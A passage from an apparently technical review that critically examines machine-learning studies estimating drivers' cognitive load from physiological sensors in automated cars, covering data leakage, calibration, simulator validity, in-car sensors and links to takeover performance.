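The scores that Angkan and colleagues published with CL-Drive in 2023 cover 13 models, eight combinations of signals and both kinds of test. Beside each accuracy they give an F1 score, which for one class is:

F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of windows the model correctly assigned to the class, FP the number it wrongly assigned to it, and FN the number it missed. Averaging F1 over the classes gives rare and common classes equal weight. In the two-class version, always answering "high" gives an F1 of 77% for "high" and zero for "low", an average of 38%. Angkan and colleagues do not say how they averaged F1, but their support vector machine with EEG alone, which was no more accurate than always answering "high", also had an F1 of 38%.

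| Classes | Test | Model and signals | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | Random split | XGBoost, all four signals (most accurate) | 83.7% | 82.1% |
| Two | New drivers | XGBoost, all four signals | 71.5% | 66.1% |
| Two | New drivers | Convolutional network on features from EEG, ECG and skin conductance (most accurate) | 76.2% | 71.7% |
| Two | Either | Always "high" | 62% | 38% |
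| Three | Random split | XGBoost, all four signals (most accurate) | 74.1% | 74.3% |
| Three | New drivers | XGBoost, all four signals | 47.1% | 44.7% |
| Three | New drivers | Convolutional network on raw EEG, ECG and eye tracking (most accurate) | 64.5% | 51.4% |
| Three | Either | Always "medium" | 41% | 19% |

The highest accuracy any model reached was 7.5 percentage points lower for new drivers than on the random split with two classes, and 9.6 points lower with three. These gaps understate the loss because they compare different models. XGBoost, the most accurate model on the random split, lost 12 points with two classes and 27 with three. With three classes, it was only 6 points more accurate for new drivers than always answering "medium". A developer who chose a model by its random-split score would have installed XGBoost, although the convolutional network was better for new drivers.

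In the two-class test, the network scored 76%, which is clearly better than always answering "high" but below the 79% scored by the rule that uses only the scenario number.

The 64.5% accuracy for three classes is harder to interpret. F1 was 13 points lower, which suggests that the network did much better on some classes than on others. The same network with the same signals was also less accurate in the random-split test (59.4%), although new drivers should be harder to classify. The stopping problem may be one reason, as Angkan and colleagues mention no separate group of drivers for deciding when to end training. The best F1 for new drivers, 53.0%, came from a different network that used features from all four signals, with an accuracy of 56.9%.

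Angkan and colleagues included EEG in every combination of signals they tested, so their results show how much other signals add to an EEG headband, but not whether a driver could do without it. In the two-class test on new drivers, the 13 models classified an average of 61.2% of windows correctly using EEG alone, slightly worse than always answering "high". Adding any one of ECG, skin conductance or eye tracking raised the average by about 3 percentage points, and adding all three raised it to 67.0%.

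The most accurate two-class network reached 70.7% accuracy with EEG alone. Adding ECG raised this to 74.7%, and then skin conductance raised it to 76.2%, but eye tracking lowered it to 75.5%. With only 21 drivers, differences of about a point could easily be chance. ECG, which added 4 points, is the most convincing addition for this network.

A network designed for the headband can do better with EEG alone. In 2025, Yang and colleagues reported that MuseCogNet, which also learns to reconstruct a smoothed copy of its input, classified three levels of load in new drivers with an accuracy of 62.7% and an F1 of 57.2%. Its accuracy was slightly lower than the 64.5% that Angkan and colleagues reached with three signals, but its F1 was nearly 6 points higher, so it performed better across all three levels. Three established network designs had accuracies of 57% to 58% in the same comparison.

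Removing the reconstruction task lowered MuseCogNet's accuracy by 1.9 points and its F1 by 2.6. Yang and colleagues do not report how scores varied between drivers, so it is hard to know whether the task would produce such a small gain again in another group of 21 drivers. Even with the task, MuseCogNet gave the wrong load level for more than a third of the windows.

### Ninety drivers with one label each

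Much higher scores come from the Swiss recordings of people in a simulated Level 3 car. For *Classification of Drivers' Workload Using Physiological Signals in Conditional Automation*, Meteier, Capallera and colleagues (2021) recorded ECG, skin conductance and breathing in 90 drivers, mostly students. Half of the drivers counted backwards aloud in twos from 3,645 for 20 minutes, at about one number every three seconds. All the drivers also had to respond to six takeover requests.

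The researchers published the recordings with those from five other experiments, covering 346 drivers in all, in *A dataset on the physiological state and behavior of drivers* (Meteier, Capallera and colleagues, 2023). The dataset labels each driver in the counting experiment only as doing the task or not doing it, so recognising the driver is enough to get the label right.

The best accuracy in the 2021 analysis was 95%, from skin conductance and breathing in 4-minute windows. It was 89% with 1-minute windows and 84% with 30-second windows. Guessing would give about 50%. Meteier and colleagues divided the windows into ten groups for testing but do not say whether they kept each driver's windows in the same group.

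One of their results could not have come from recognising drivers, however. When they treated the full 20 minutes as a single window, each driver contributed only one example, so no driver appeared in both the training and the test data. Accuracy with ECG and breathing was still 94%. That figure may be somewhat too high, because they selected features before dividing the drivers into groups. Of 122 features, they kept those that differed significantly between drivers who counted and those who did not, and about six would have passed that test by chance if counting had no effect.

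A more serious doubt is that the models may have detected speech rather than cognitive load. Breathing alone gave an accuracy of 88%, while skin conductance, which speech affects less directly, gave 73%. Meteier and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies only to load from a continuous spoken task.

The drivers' own ratings add to this doubt. Counters rated their overall workload only moderately higher than non-counters did (4.6 against 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 10), but the gap in mental demand was much larger (Cohen's d = 1.73). If mental demand ratings in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, the best cut-off would assign about 81% of drivers to the right group. A model that assigns 94% correctly separates the groups better than these ratings do, which would be unsurprising if it had learned to detect talking.

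Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Workload Estimation in Conditionally Automated Vehicles Using Transformer Network*, trained a transformer on data from the same experiment. They reduced 56 features to seven, including heart rate, average skin conductance and the time taken to breathe in and out. They used 60-second windows starting every 2 seconds, which gave about 570 windows per driver and 51,000 in total. Accuracy was 89% on drivers who were not in the training data, compared with 94.4% when the same drivers were in both the training and test data.

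The 94.4% is of little practical interest. Neighbouring windows share 58 of their 60 seconds, so if Wang and colleagues picked a random tenth of the windows for testing, about 99% of those would have had an almost identical neighbour in the training data. They do not say whether they split the data by single windows or longer stretches. Either way, all windows from one driver have the same label, so the model could have recognised the driver and so predicted the label.

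The 89% is much better, and the transformer lost less accuracy with new drivers than the five other methods did. A long short-term memory network, an older design for sequences, reached 83% with new drivers, and a method based on decision trees reached 79%. But the 51,000 windows come from only 90 people, with one label per person. If the model tends to get all of a driver's windows right or all of them wrong, the 95% margin of error on the 89% is about 6 or 7 points either way, so the lead over the older network is less certain than it would be with 51,000 independent windows.

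Wang and colleagues adjusted for individual differences by rescaling each feature to the driver's own range, so that the lowest value became 0 and the highest became 1. Like any adjustment based on a whole recording, this uses data from later than the moment being estimated. When each driver has only one label, the rescaling also removes differences in overall level between the labels. For example, heart rate might range from 60 to 80 beats per minute in a driver who is not counting and from 75 to 95 in a driver who is, but both ranges become 0 to 1.

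If the range came from the 20-minute drive alone, the rescaling would have removed the overall rise that load is supposed to cause. The transformer would then have had to use how the signals moved within their range, such as a steady decline as a driver got used to counting. Such a pattern might help little in the first few minutes of a phone call.

Another experiment in the same Swiss collection provides a better test. Drivers did visual and auditory 1-back and 3-back tasks during automated driving, with periods of no task for comparison, and rated the mental demand of each sequence. A model could not estimate load here by recognising the driver, and the visual tasks might avoid the effects of speech if drivers answered by hand.

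### Three load levels and the last ten seconds

The highest accuracy for three levels of load comes from a model tested on drivers who were also in its training data. He, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Classification of Driver Cognitive Load*, used recordings of 33 people from the letter-counting experiment, with no task, 1-back and 2-back as the three levels. Always guessing the same level would be right a third of the time. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was right 97.8% of the time with eye tracking, heart rate and skin conductance. Without eye tracking, its accuracy was about 73%, a figure that later papers often quote for this study.

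He and colleagues did not test their models on new people because they considered 33 drivers too few. Instead, they took 100 seconds of data from each drive, trained on the first 90 and tested on the last 10. They avoided a fully random split because neighbouring moments were correlated. Their test is still easy, because most eye features were averages over 10-second windows. If each window covered the preceding 10 seconds, a measurement 3 seconds into the test period would have drawn on 7 seconds of training data.

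Each level of load also had its own drive, so a model could learn to recognise the drive rather than the load. For example, a driver's skin conductance might be about 4.8 µS in the drive with no task, 5.6 in the 1-back drive and 5.2 in the 2-back drive (invented figures). Load might explain these differences, but so might the order of the drives and the warmth of the room. In either case, skin conductance in the last 10 seconds would be enough to identify the drive.

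This could explain why skin conductance helped so much here. Adding it to eye tracking raised the random forest's accuracy from 86.7% to about 96%, while adding heart rate raised it only to about 90%. In the Swiss experiment, which used one window per driver, skin conductance was the weakest signal. The second-best method in the study by He and colleagues labelled each moment by finding the two most similar moments in the training data. It was right 97.2% of the time, and near-copies of the training data in the test data could also explain how such a simple method did so well.

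Some models lose much less accuracy with new drivers. In their review of earlier work, Wang and colleagues list a recurrent neural network that used EEG, ECG and skin conductance to detect whether drivers were doing a secondary task during manual driving. It was right 88% of the time for known drivers and 86% for new ones. However, detecting a secondary task is easier than judging how hard it is.

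Meteier and colleagues describe an experiment closer to the contract call, in which Darzi and colleagues had 21 people drive a simulator in four 45-minute sessions with varying weather, traffic and secondary tasks. Using only body signals from 4-minute scenarios, a classifier detected phone use with 81.8% accuracy. Breathing rate was one of its two most useful features, so it is again unclear how much of the result came from talking. The test was leave-one-out, but Meteier and colleagues do not say whether it left out one driver or one recording at a time.

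### New tasks and other kinds of driver

Leaving a driver out of the training data still tests the model on the same tasks, in the same simulator and usually with the same equipment. A model that has learned to detect the n-back task could pass this test and fail when the driver is discussing a contract. *REVELIO* (Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues, 2025) tested this by combining recordings from a laboratory n-back task, a driving simulator and two video games. One game required players to plan and switch between tasks under time pressure, and the other relied more on vision and continuous hand movements.

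The driving data came from ADABase, a dataset that Oppelt and colleagues published in 2022. It covers 51 people who did an n-back task and drove a simulator while the researchers recorded their hearts, skin, muscles, breathing, eyes and faces. REVELIO added 45 gaming sessions with the same types of sensor, for a total of 96 sessions and 83 people. The labels give the difficulty of the task, such as 1-back or 3-back.

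Oppelt and colleagues scored the models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen high-load window gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen low-load one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Combining all the signals gave up to 0.87. Eye tracking alone gave up to 0.83, facial movements 0.74, and the heart, skin and other body signals 0.62.

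On these figures, the body sensors alone were only modestly better than chance, and combining all the sensors added 0.04 to the score from eye tracking alone. The advantage of eye tracking may not carry over fully to a car, because a harder level of a game usually looks different from an easy one.

Oppelt and colleagues found that their models' probabilities stayed reasonably accurate when the training data included the activity being tested, but the classifier failed in some applications when they left that activity out. They had kept the equipment and labelling consistent across activities, so a change of sensors is unlikely to be the main reason. The models had probably learned signs of load that were partly specific to particular tasks. A good score on new drivers doing an n-back task is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will estimate load in drivers who are having a conversation.

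The drivers used to test the systems in these studies were also much like the drivers used to train them. The average age was about 24 in the Swiss experiment, 27 in CL-Drive and 28 in the study by He and colleagues, who recruited nobody over 35. Meteier and colleagues cite a desk experiment by Ferreira and colleagues that tested younger and older adults on two kinds of task. Accuracy for people outside the training data ranged from 64% to 86%, with the best results mostly from the younger group. A 70-year-old buyer would differ more in age from the training group than any driver in the simulator tests did.

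### What a short personal calibration could add

One response is to calibrate the system to each owner. The simplest way is to record a baseline while the driver has no extra task. Angkan and colleagues recorded two minutes before each scenario, and Meteier and colleagues recorded five minutes of automated driving.

A few minutes may be enough to estimate a driver's average heart rate. If heart rate varies between separate one-minute windows with a standard deviation of 3 beats per minute, the average of five windows would have a standard error of about 3 ÷ √5 = 1.3 beats per minute. That is small compared with the rise of about 10 beats per minute that Huang and colleagues measured with an n-back task.

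But a baseline does not show how strongly the driver responds to load. Heart rate might rise by 15 beats per minute in one person and by 3 in another during the same conversation. To learn this, the system also needs examples of the driver under high load. The models of He and colleagues had 90 seconds of data from every driver at each of three levels (no task, 1-back and 2-back), or four and a half minutes per driver. The drivers also needed instructions, practice and a separate drive for each level.

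That is a lot to ask of a car owner, who would have to do a demanding memory task either while driving or in a parked car, where the signals might differ. Recording a baseline would be easier, but if the contract call began before the car left the driveway, the system could record high load as normal and then fail to detect it for the rest of the journey.

It is still uncertain how much a calibration would improve accuracy. The gap between 94% and 89% in the study by Wang and colleagues does not estimate this, because if all of a driver's samples have the same label, one labelled sample reveals the label of the rest. Meteier and colleagues gave their models both the uncorrected features and the differences from baseline, but did not report how the models performed without the differences. Their published dataset includes features with and without the correction, so other researchers could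 make that comparison.

A calibration would also have to keep working on later days. Angkan et al., Meteier et al. and He et al. each tested their models on data from the same visit as the training data, with the electrodes still in place. A car owner would put the sensors on again each morning, after a different night's sleep and perhaps a different amount of coffee. A fair test would calibrate the model on one day and score it on another, on a task not used for calibration.

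## Do the estimates hold up outside the conditions they were trained in?

A model calibrated to one driver may still not work on all of that driver's trips. During the contract call, traffic may build up, the driver may switch the automation off, or the driver may become sleepy, and each of these changes the signals the model uses to estimate mental load. Sunlight and loose electrodes can change them too. Most of the models described so far were trained on simulator drives in which researchers controlled the traffic and the task and monitored the sensors.

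### Traffic and cruise control

In their 2025 skin conductance experiment, Halin and colleagues had 28 people make six simulator drives of about eight minutes each. Traffic was light (37 other vehicles), medium (80 vehicles) or medium with three stretches of roadworks. People drove at each level once with spoken sums and once without, and could switch adaptive cruise control on or off whenever they liked. Electrodes on the sole of the left foot recorded these average skin conductance levels, presumably in microsiemens, although the paper gives no unit:

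| Traffic | No sums, cruise control off | No sums, cruise control on | Sums, cruise control off | Sums, cruise control on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 6.3 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Medium | 6.4 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Medium with roadworks | 5.8 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

In medium traffic, skin conductance level averaged 6.4 µS in undistracted drivers with cruise control off and 6.5 µS in distracted drivers with it on, so a car could not distinguish these two states by this measure alone. With cruise control off, drivers doing sums at roadworks averaged 6.2 µS, slightly less than the 6.3 µS of drivers with no extra task in light traffic. A system using only skin conductance level could therefore mistake a distracted driver at roadworks for an undistracted one in light traffic.

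Averaged over the other conditions, the sums raised skin conductance by about 0.5 µS. Cruise control lowered it by about 0.3 µS, and it was about 0.4 µS lower in drives with roadworks than in light traffic. These differences are small compared with the variation between people (standard deviation 3.1 to 3.6 µS). If readings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen distracted driver would have a higher reading than a randomly chosen undistracted one only about 54% of the time. The effect of the sums was still statistically significant because the analysis compared each driver's readings with their own readings in other conditions, as a car would have to do.

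A continuous conversation might have a larger effect. The sums came only about three times a minute, so an average over the whole drive includes the gaps between them, as it does with gaze.

Cruise control changed the brief skin responses more than the sums did. The responses became larger and more frequent with the sums, which added about 0.4 a minute, but cruise control removed about 0.65 a minute. At the roadworks, the responses were larger than in light traffic, but the skin conductance level, measured with the same electrodes, was lower. Halin and colleagues had not expected the level to fall there.

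A car could correct for some of this, because it can detect whether cruise control is on and count the vehicles around it. The experiment found no significant interactions between sums, traffic and cruise control, so their effects may simply add together. If they do, the software could subtract the usual effect of cruise control before estimating load. But 28 drivers are too few to rule out modest interactions, and because the drivers chose when to use cruise control, the size of its effect is uncertain.

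### When the car does the driving

Cruise control leaves the steering to the driver, so full automation might change the signals further. In *Driver Attention Assessment Using Physiological Measures from EEG, ECG, and EDA Signals*, Aminosharieh Najafi, Affanni and colleagues (2023) put 17 people in a simulator with a moving seat and a virtual reality headset. The participants drove 14 km past six sets of roadworks, then sat through a similar drive with the car in control. Average heart rate, EEG beta power and sweat gland activity were higher when they were driving. The researchers measured sweat gland activity as skin potential, a small voltage between the palm and the back of the hand. The difference in sweat gland activity was significant in one statistical test and narrowly missed significance in another.

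Everyone drove manually first, so part of the difference could come from people relaxing over time. Steering is also physical work, and *Stress Evaluation in Simulated Autonomous and Manual Driving* attributes some of the higher heart rate in manual driving to physical activity and cautions that this makes the two modes hard to compare. A model trained on manual driving might therefore estimate a lower mental load when the driver has only stopped steering.

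Aminosharieh Najafi and colleagues also tested ten people with manual driving, a cautious automated car and an erratic one, in random order. Beta power was lower with the cautious car than in manual driving, but did not differ significantly between the erratic car and manual driving. A car's driving style may therefore affect the signals as much as whether the car is driving itself. A software update that changed how sharply the car brakes could shift a driver's readings even if the driver's tasks stayed the same.

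In an earlier review, *The psychobiology of using automated driving systems*, Meinlschmidt, Stalujanis and Tegethoff (2019) covered five studies with 194 people. Heart rate tended to be lower under automation, as in the experiment by Aminosharieh Najafi and colleagues. Skin conductance activity tended to be higher, whereas Halin and colleagues found it was lower with cruise control on.

One possible reason is that most of the reviewed studies did not randomise the order of drives with and without automation. Skin conductance can drift up or down during a session, and that drift could be mistaken for an effect of automation.

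Unease about the automation may also play a part. *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults’ Autonomic Arousal* describes an experiment in which heart rate fell during semi-automated driving whether the warnings before a takeover were reliable, misleading or absent, but skin responses grew larger when the warnings were misleading or absent. Drivers who aren't steering may have a lower heart rate yet sweat more because they worry that the car will do something wrong. In the experiment by Halin and colleagues, drivers could turn cruise control off whenever they disliked it, so they probably had much less reason for unease. This explanation is plausible, but five studies, most of which did not randomise the automation, cannot confirm it.

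On real roads, the difference in cognitive load between manual and Level 2 driving may be close to zero. In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2021), 71 people drove four production cars on interstate highways in Utah, with the automation on and off. Heart rate, RMSSD and reaction times in the detection response task did not differ between the two. The drivers were new to the technology and were told to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road, so they still had much to do.

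*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 47 comparisons of workload in manual and Level 2 driving. The average difference was 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15), and physiological measures alone also showed no significant difference. Drivers rated manual driving as clearly more demanding in studies that gave them a second task in both modes (0.58 standard deviations), but not in studies without one.

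These results suggest that a load model might need little correction when a supervising driver switches to Level 2. They provide less evidence about Level 3, where the driver may stop watching the road. They are also averages across drivers with different amounts of practice. In one on-road study that Vasta and Biondi describe, only people experienced with the automation rated it as less demanding than manual driving. A new owner's normal readings might change over the first few months, which would make a calibration from the first week out of date.

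Automation could also weaken the body's response to stressful events. In the meta-analysis *Sensitivity of Physiological Measures of Acute Driver Stress*, these events raised heart rate by 0.47 standard deviations in manual driving and by a non-significant 0.09 in automated driving. The automated figure comes from only three studies and does not differ significantly from the manual one, so researchers would need to test the difference experimentally before adjusting a model for it.

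### Drowsiness, stress and coffee

Mental tasks tend to wake people up, which makes it hard to separate the effects of load from those of alertness. In *Revisiting Interactions of Multiple Driver States in Heterogenous Population and Cognitive Tasks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 42 people each make 21 short drives in a simulated Level 3 car. Each drive had either no extra task or one of the following: one of three n-back tasks, counting backwards in threes or fives, or a spoken puzzle about directions. After each drive, participants rated their load and sleepiness.

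Every task raised load and lowered sleepiness. Compared with no task, 2-back raised the load rating by 9.3 points on a scale that went up to 20 and lowered the sleepiness rating by 0.7 points. Even 0-back, in which people only repeat digits, lowered sleepiness by 0.3 points. A model trained to distinguish 2-back from no task may therefore partly be distinguishing alert drivers from sleepy ones.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate load from sleepiness with a method called double machine learning. The software uses sleepiness and other background factors to predict both the load rating and a measure such as heart rate, then checks whether the errors in the two predictions are related. After accounting for sleepiness, the researchers found no heart, skin, breathing or eye measure that was significantly related to load. Some eye movements were still related to sleepiness after correcting for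 load. The researchers suggest that earlier findings about load, including wider pupils, may have been joint effects of load and sleepiness.

That conclusion is probably too strong. Mental effort may affect the body partly by making people more alert, in which case correcting for sleepiness removes part of the real effect of load. The lack of a significant relation in 42 people also does not show that there is none. Even so, at a given level of load, sleepier drivers had smaller skin responses and higher RMSSD, which are also the expected signs of low load. A system could therefore mistake a tired driver on a difficult call for one under low load.

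Age complicates this further, because older participants reported a larger rise in load during the directions puzzle than younger ones did, and more sleepiness during the 1-back and 2-back tasks. Nobody in the experiment was over 53, so it cannot show how large these differences are at 70.

The experiments offer almost no evidence on caffeine because they are designed to exclude it. Wang and colleagues told participants to avoid it for 24 hours, and Aminosharieh Najafi and colleagues for at least two hours. Short sleep can also rule people out, and Lohani and colleagues turned away anyone who had slept less than six hours. Such rules make the results easier to interpret, but many commuters drive after five hours' sleep and two cups of coffee, and a model trained under these rules has no data from such drivers.

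A load model also has to distinguish mental load from stress. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (Shahriar, 2025) reports accuracies of 89% to 98% for recognising load, stress and exercise from wristband data. However, the load and stress recordings came from different people in different experiments, so the results do not show whether the same wristband could tell a stressed driver from a mentally loaded one.

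Gül and colleagues recorded several states in the same drivers: normal, distracted, alert, stressed, relaxed and drowsy. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.94 for drivers in the training data and 0.485 for new drivers, where guessing would give about 0.17. For new drivers, the car's motion alone gave 0.408, and adding EEG and pulse signals raised this to 0.485. In a partly automated car, the motion would reflect the automation rather than the driver, so most of that performance might disappear. The states were also partly acted. Participants did the drowsy drives when they said they were tired, but they also blinked slowly and nodded on purpose.

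A more promising approach is to use the timing of events. In *Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring*, Avramidis, Zhou and colleagues (2025) staged stressful events during 44 simulator drives by 31 people. They modelled physiological responses to single events separately from slow changes over the drive, and the responses corresponded to changes in how people controlled the car. A car that detects when the vehicle ahead brakes could likewise treat a jump in heart rate two seconds later as a fright and leave it out of the load estimate.

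### What a simulator leaves out

In a simulator, researchers can repeat the same merge for every driver and overload people safely. But *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues, 2026) argues that simulators often fail to reproduce the unpredictability and psychological pressure of real driving. If real traffic keeps drivers more aroused throughout, their baseline heart rate and skin conductance will differ from those measured in the laboratory.

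Many simulators, including the one Wang and colleagues used, do not move. In a real car, drivers tense their muscles in bends and brace when the car brakes, which can affect both the heart and the electrodes. Road vibration shakes cables and sensors. Sunlight changes pupil size and heats the cabin, whereas the virtual reality headset that Aminosharieh Najafi and colleagues used blocked all light from the room. Simulators also make some people sick because what they see doesn't match what they feel, and nausea causes sweating.

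A simulator has relative validity if a change, such as an added phone call, moves a measure in the same direction as on the road, and absolute validity if the measure has the same value in both places. Relative validity is enough for comparing two dashboard designs. But if a car acts when a load estimate passes a fixed threshold, the simulator used for training needs close to absolute validity, or the estimator needs new training data from the road.

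Vasta and Biondi provide some evidence of relative validity. Half of the 26 groups of drivers in their workload analysis drove on roads and half in simulators, and the difference in workload between manual and Level 2 driving did not depend on the setting. However, drivers in the simulator studies took up other activities much more when the automation was on (0.76 standard deviations), while the on-road studies found no significant increase (0.11). Only three groups in that comparison used simulators, but it would make sense for drivers to take more risks when a crash can't hurt them.

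### Tests on real roads

Researchers have been estimating cognitive load on real roads for more than a decade. *Classifying Driver Workload Using Physiological and Driving Performance Data* (Solovey, Zec and colleagues, 2014) used heart rate, skin conductance and measures of how people drove to distinguish driving during a spoken 2-back task from driving with no added task, with 89% accuracy. The driving measures would not be available while a car steers itself.

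*Cognitive Load Estimation in the Wild* (Fridman, Reimer and colleagues, 2018) used only video of the driver's eyes to distinguish three levels of n-back in 92 drivers on real roads, with 86.1% accuracy. This suggests that eye movements can carry information about load even in changing light, but the load again came from a memory task with a fixed rhythm.

In practice, drivers' activities are more varied than the listening tasks that supply most of the training data. *Assessing the physiological effect of non-driving-related task performance* (Coyne, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of an hour of Level 3 driving in which 75% of participants used a phone, 60% read and 50% browsed on a tablet. Unlike listening, these activities occupy the eyes and hands.

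Ordinary driving also changes the signals, even without a second task. *Physiologically Grounded Driver Behavior Classification* (2026) cites research on over 800 hours of everyday driving, in which heart rate variability and skin conductance correlated with speed changes, acceleration and steering. A model used on the road would have to separate those effects from those of a conversation.

The 2026 study by Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues is closer to the intended use. Four men drove a Toyota Prius with Level 2 software on public highways in one intensive session each, wearing a wristband that recorded pulse, skin conductance, temperature and movement. A co-pilot took them through 16 scenarios, which varied whether they looked at the road, their head position, whether their hands were on the wheel and whether something unexpected happened. The researchers sorted the data into four levels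 of "awareness", which is related to takeover readiness but differs from cognitive load.

Models trained on a single driver were right 92.7% of the time on other data from that driver. Models trained on three drivers were right only about 54% of the time on the fourth. Always guessing the most common level would be right for 31% to 36% of windows, so a little of what the models learned carried over between people.

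The 92.7% is less impressive than it looks because the researchers split overlapping 30-second windows at random between the training and test sets, so about 91% of the test windows would have had a near-copy in the training data. The wristband also recorded arm movement. If the awareness labels depended partly on whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, a model could have predicted them from arm position without detecting anything about the driver's mental state.

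Road experiments remove some of the danger too. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues paused whenever the co-pilot saw a hazard. Lohani and colleagues had an assistant in the passenger seat and excluded stretches where the driver had to respond to an event, for example by pulling over for an emergency vehicle. These precautions are sensible, but they exclude the moments when a car would most need a load estimate.

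### Lost signals and daily wear

Published accuracies usually describe only the data left after cleaning. Wang and colleagues lost 62 of their 882 drives to technical problems. Halin and colleagues discarded all the skin data from one person because of poor quality. The driving dataset from Oppelt and colleagues has gaps from causes including noise, detached electrodes and closed eyes. Shahriar kept only time windows in which every sensor had worked.

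In a car, how often the system can produce an estimate matters as much as how accurate its estimates are. If four sensors each work 95% of the time and fail independently, all four work at once only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The software would need either a model that works with missing signals or a way to report that it has no reliable estimate.

Researchers also clean some of the data by hand. Lohani and colleagues visually inspected every R peak in their ECG recordings and corrected those the software had misplaced, including errors caused by yawning and checking blind spots. Drivers check blind spots often, and a car would have to correct such errors by itself within seconds.

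Good engineering can reduce the noise. Aminosharieh Najafi and colleagues built a wireless headset with a ten-hour battery and six EEG electrodes, including two over the visual areas that consumer headbands miss. They estimated that muscle activity made up only about 2% of the signal's power, and the heartbeat about 3.5%. They also measured skin conductance on both hands. A real response appears in both hands, while turning the wheel usually disturbs one more than the other, so their software used the steadier signal when the two disagreed. However, the driver had to wear electrodes on the head, chest and both hands.

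Volunteers wear these sensors for one visit, and a researcher attaches them. Nobody in these experiments had to put the sensors on alone every morning, keep them charged and wear them in summer, so we can't tell from the results how many drivers would. The wristband that Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues chose seems the easiest of these devices to use daily, but its pulse signal is less exact than a chest ECG. Aminosharieh Najafi and colleagues suggest building EEG electrodes into glasses or a hat and skin electrodes into gloves. Some owners will leave any such device at home, so a safety function would still have to work without it.

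### Sensors in the car itself

Building the sensors into the car avoids this problem, since the driver has nothing to put on.

| Sensor | What it records | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electrodes in the seat | The heart's voltage, through clothing | Clothing, humidity and shifting in the seat |
| Motion sensors in the seat | Tiny movements of the body with each heartbeat | Road vibration |
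| Electrodes in the steering wheel | The heart's voltage, through the hands | No signal when the hands are off the wheel |
| Radar | Movement of the chest from breathing and heartbeat | Vibration and movement of the driver |
| Camera | Gaze, blinks, head position and sometimes pupil size | Sunglasses, shadows and changing light |

According to Aminosharieh Najafi and colleagues, the seat, steering-wheel and radar sensors are less accurate than wearable sensors and more sensitive to humidity, vibration and clothing. They may still be accurate enough to measure average heart rate, though perhaps not RMSSD. None of them measures brain activity, and only electrodes that touch the skin can measure skin conductance.

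The steering wheel is a particularly poor place for a sensor in a hands-free car, because the signal stops when the automation takes over. A camera keeps working, and many cars already have one. It also records eye measures, which did better than heart and skin measures in the tests by Oppelt and colleagues. If the driver wears sunglasses, however, the camera may record little more than head position.

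## Does high load predict a worse takeover?

Body signals would be useful as a safety input only if signals recorded before a takeover request predict how the takeover will go. This does not follow from the claims that a mentally demanding task changes how people take over and that body signals register the demand. Suppose that heart rate has a correlation of 0.5 with load, and load has a correlation of 0.2 with takeover time. If load is the only thing that connects heart rate to takeover time, their correlation is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and heart rate accounts for about 1% of the variation in takeover time.

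### What counts as a worse takeover

Researchers judge takeovers by their speed and quality. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) measures takeover time from the request, or from the hazard if the car gives no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. This intervention may come well before the driver has full control.

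Takeover quality describes how the driver then handles the car. Common measures are the hardest braking or swerving, how far the car strays in its lane, whether it hits anything, and the shortest time to collision during the manoeuvre:

time to collision = distance to the obstacle ÷ closing speed

A car approaching a stationary lorry at 25 metres a second has a time to collision of 2 seconds when the lorry is 50 metres away.

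A slow takeover can be a good one. Zhang and colleagues cite a review in which drivers took over in an average of 1.14 seconds when the time budget was 3 seconds and 3.04 seconds when it was 7. They also describe a review in which longer budgets led to slower but better takeovers. Drivers use the time they have, and one who spends an extra second checking a mirror may be safer for it. Average takeover times in single experiments range from 0.87 seconds, for braking at a red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, for a request with a one-minute countdown.

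Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most important for a car to identify. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites research in which non-urgent takeovers lasted between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow ones.

### Thinking, looking and holding a phone

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. They compared conditions within each study, compared the studies with each other, and combined both comparisons in one model. In all three analyses, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when they could hear or feel the request. Drivers also took over faster when they had no handheld device and no visual task. The paper's summary of consistent effects does not include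 purely mental tasks.

In an earlier model by Gold, Happee and Bengler, which Zhang and colleagues describe, the mental load of the driver's other task also made little difference to takeover time, which depended on the time budget, the traffic and practice. The model used data from six simulator experiments. In all of them two crashed cars blocked the lane, so the model does not show whether load matters more in other situations.

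*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) pooled 51 experiments and examined takeover quality as well as takeover time. Doing a task other than driving made takeovers worse, particularly when the task needed the same mental resources as driving. Multiple resource theory predicts this, and under its scoring the contract call conflicts less with driving than reading a message does. A meta-analysis limited to Level 3 automation, *Overall effects of non-driving related activities’ characteristics on takeover performance*, found longer takeover times after activities that occupied the hands or blocked the view of the road.

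*Predicting Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) cites two experiments in which a visual task on a handheld device led to worse takeovers and more collisions, while drivers with an auditory task did about as well as those with no task.

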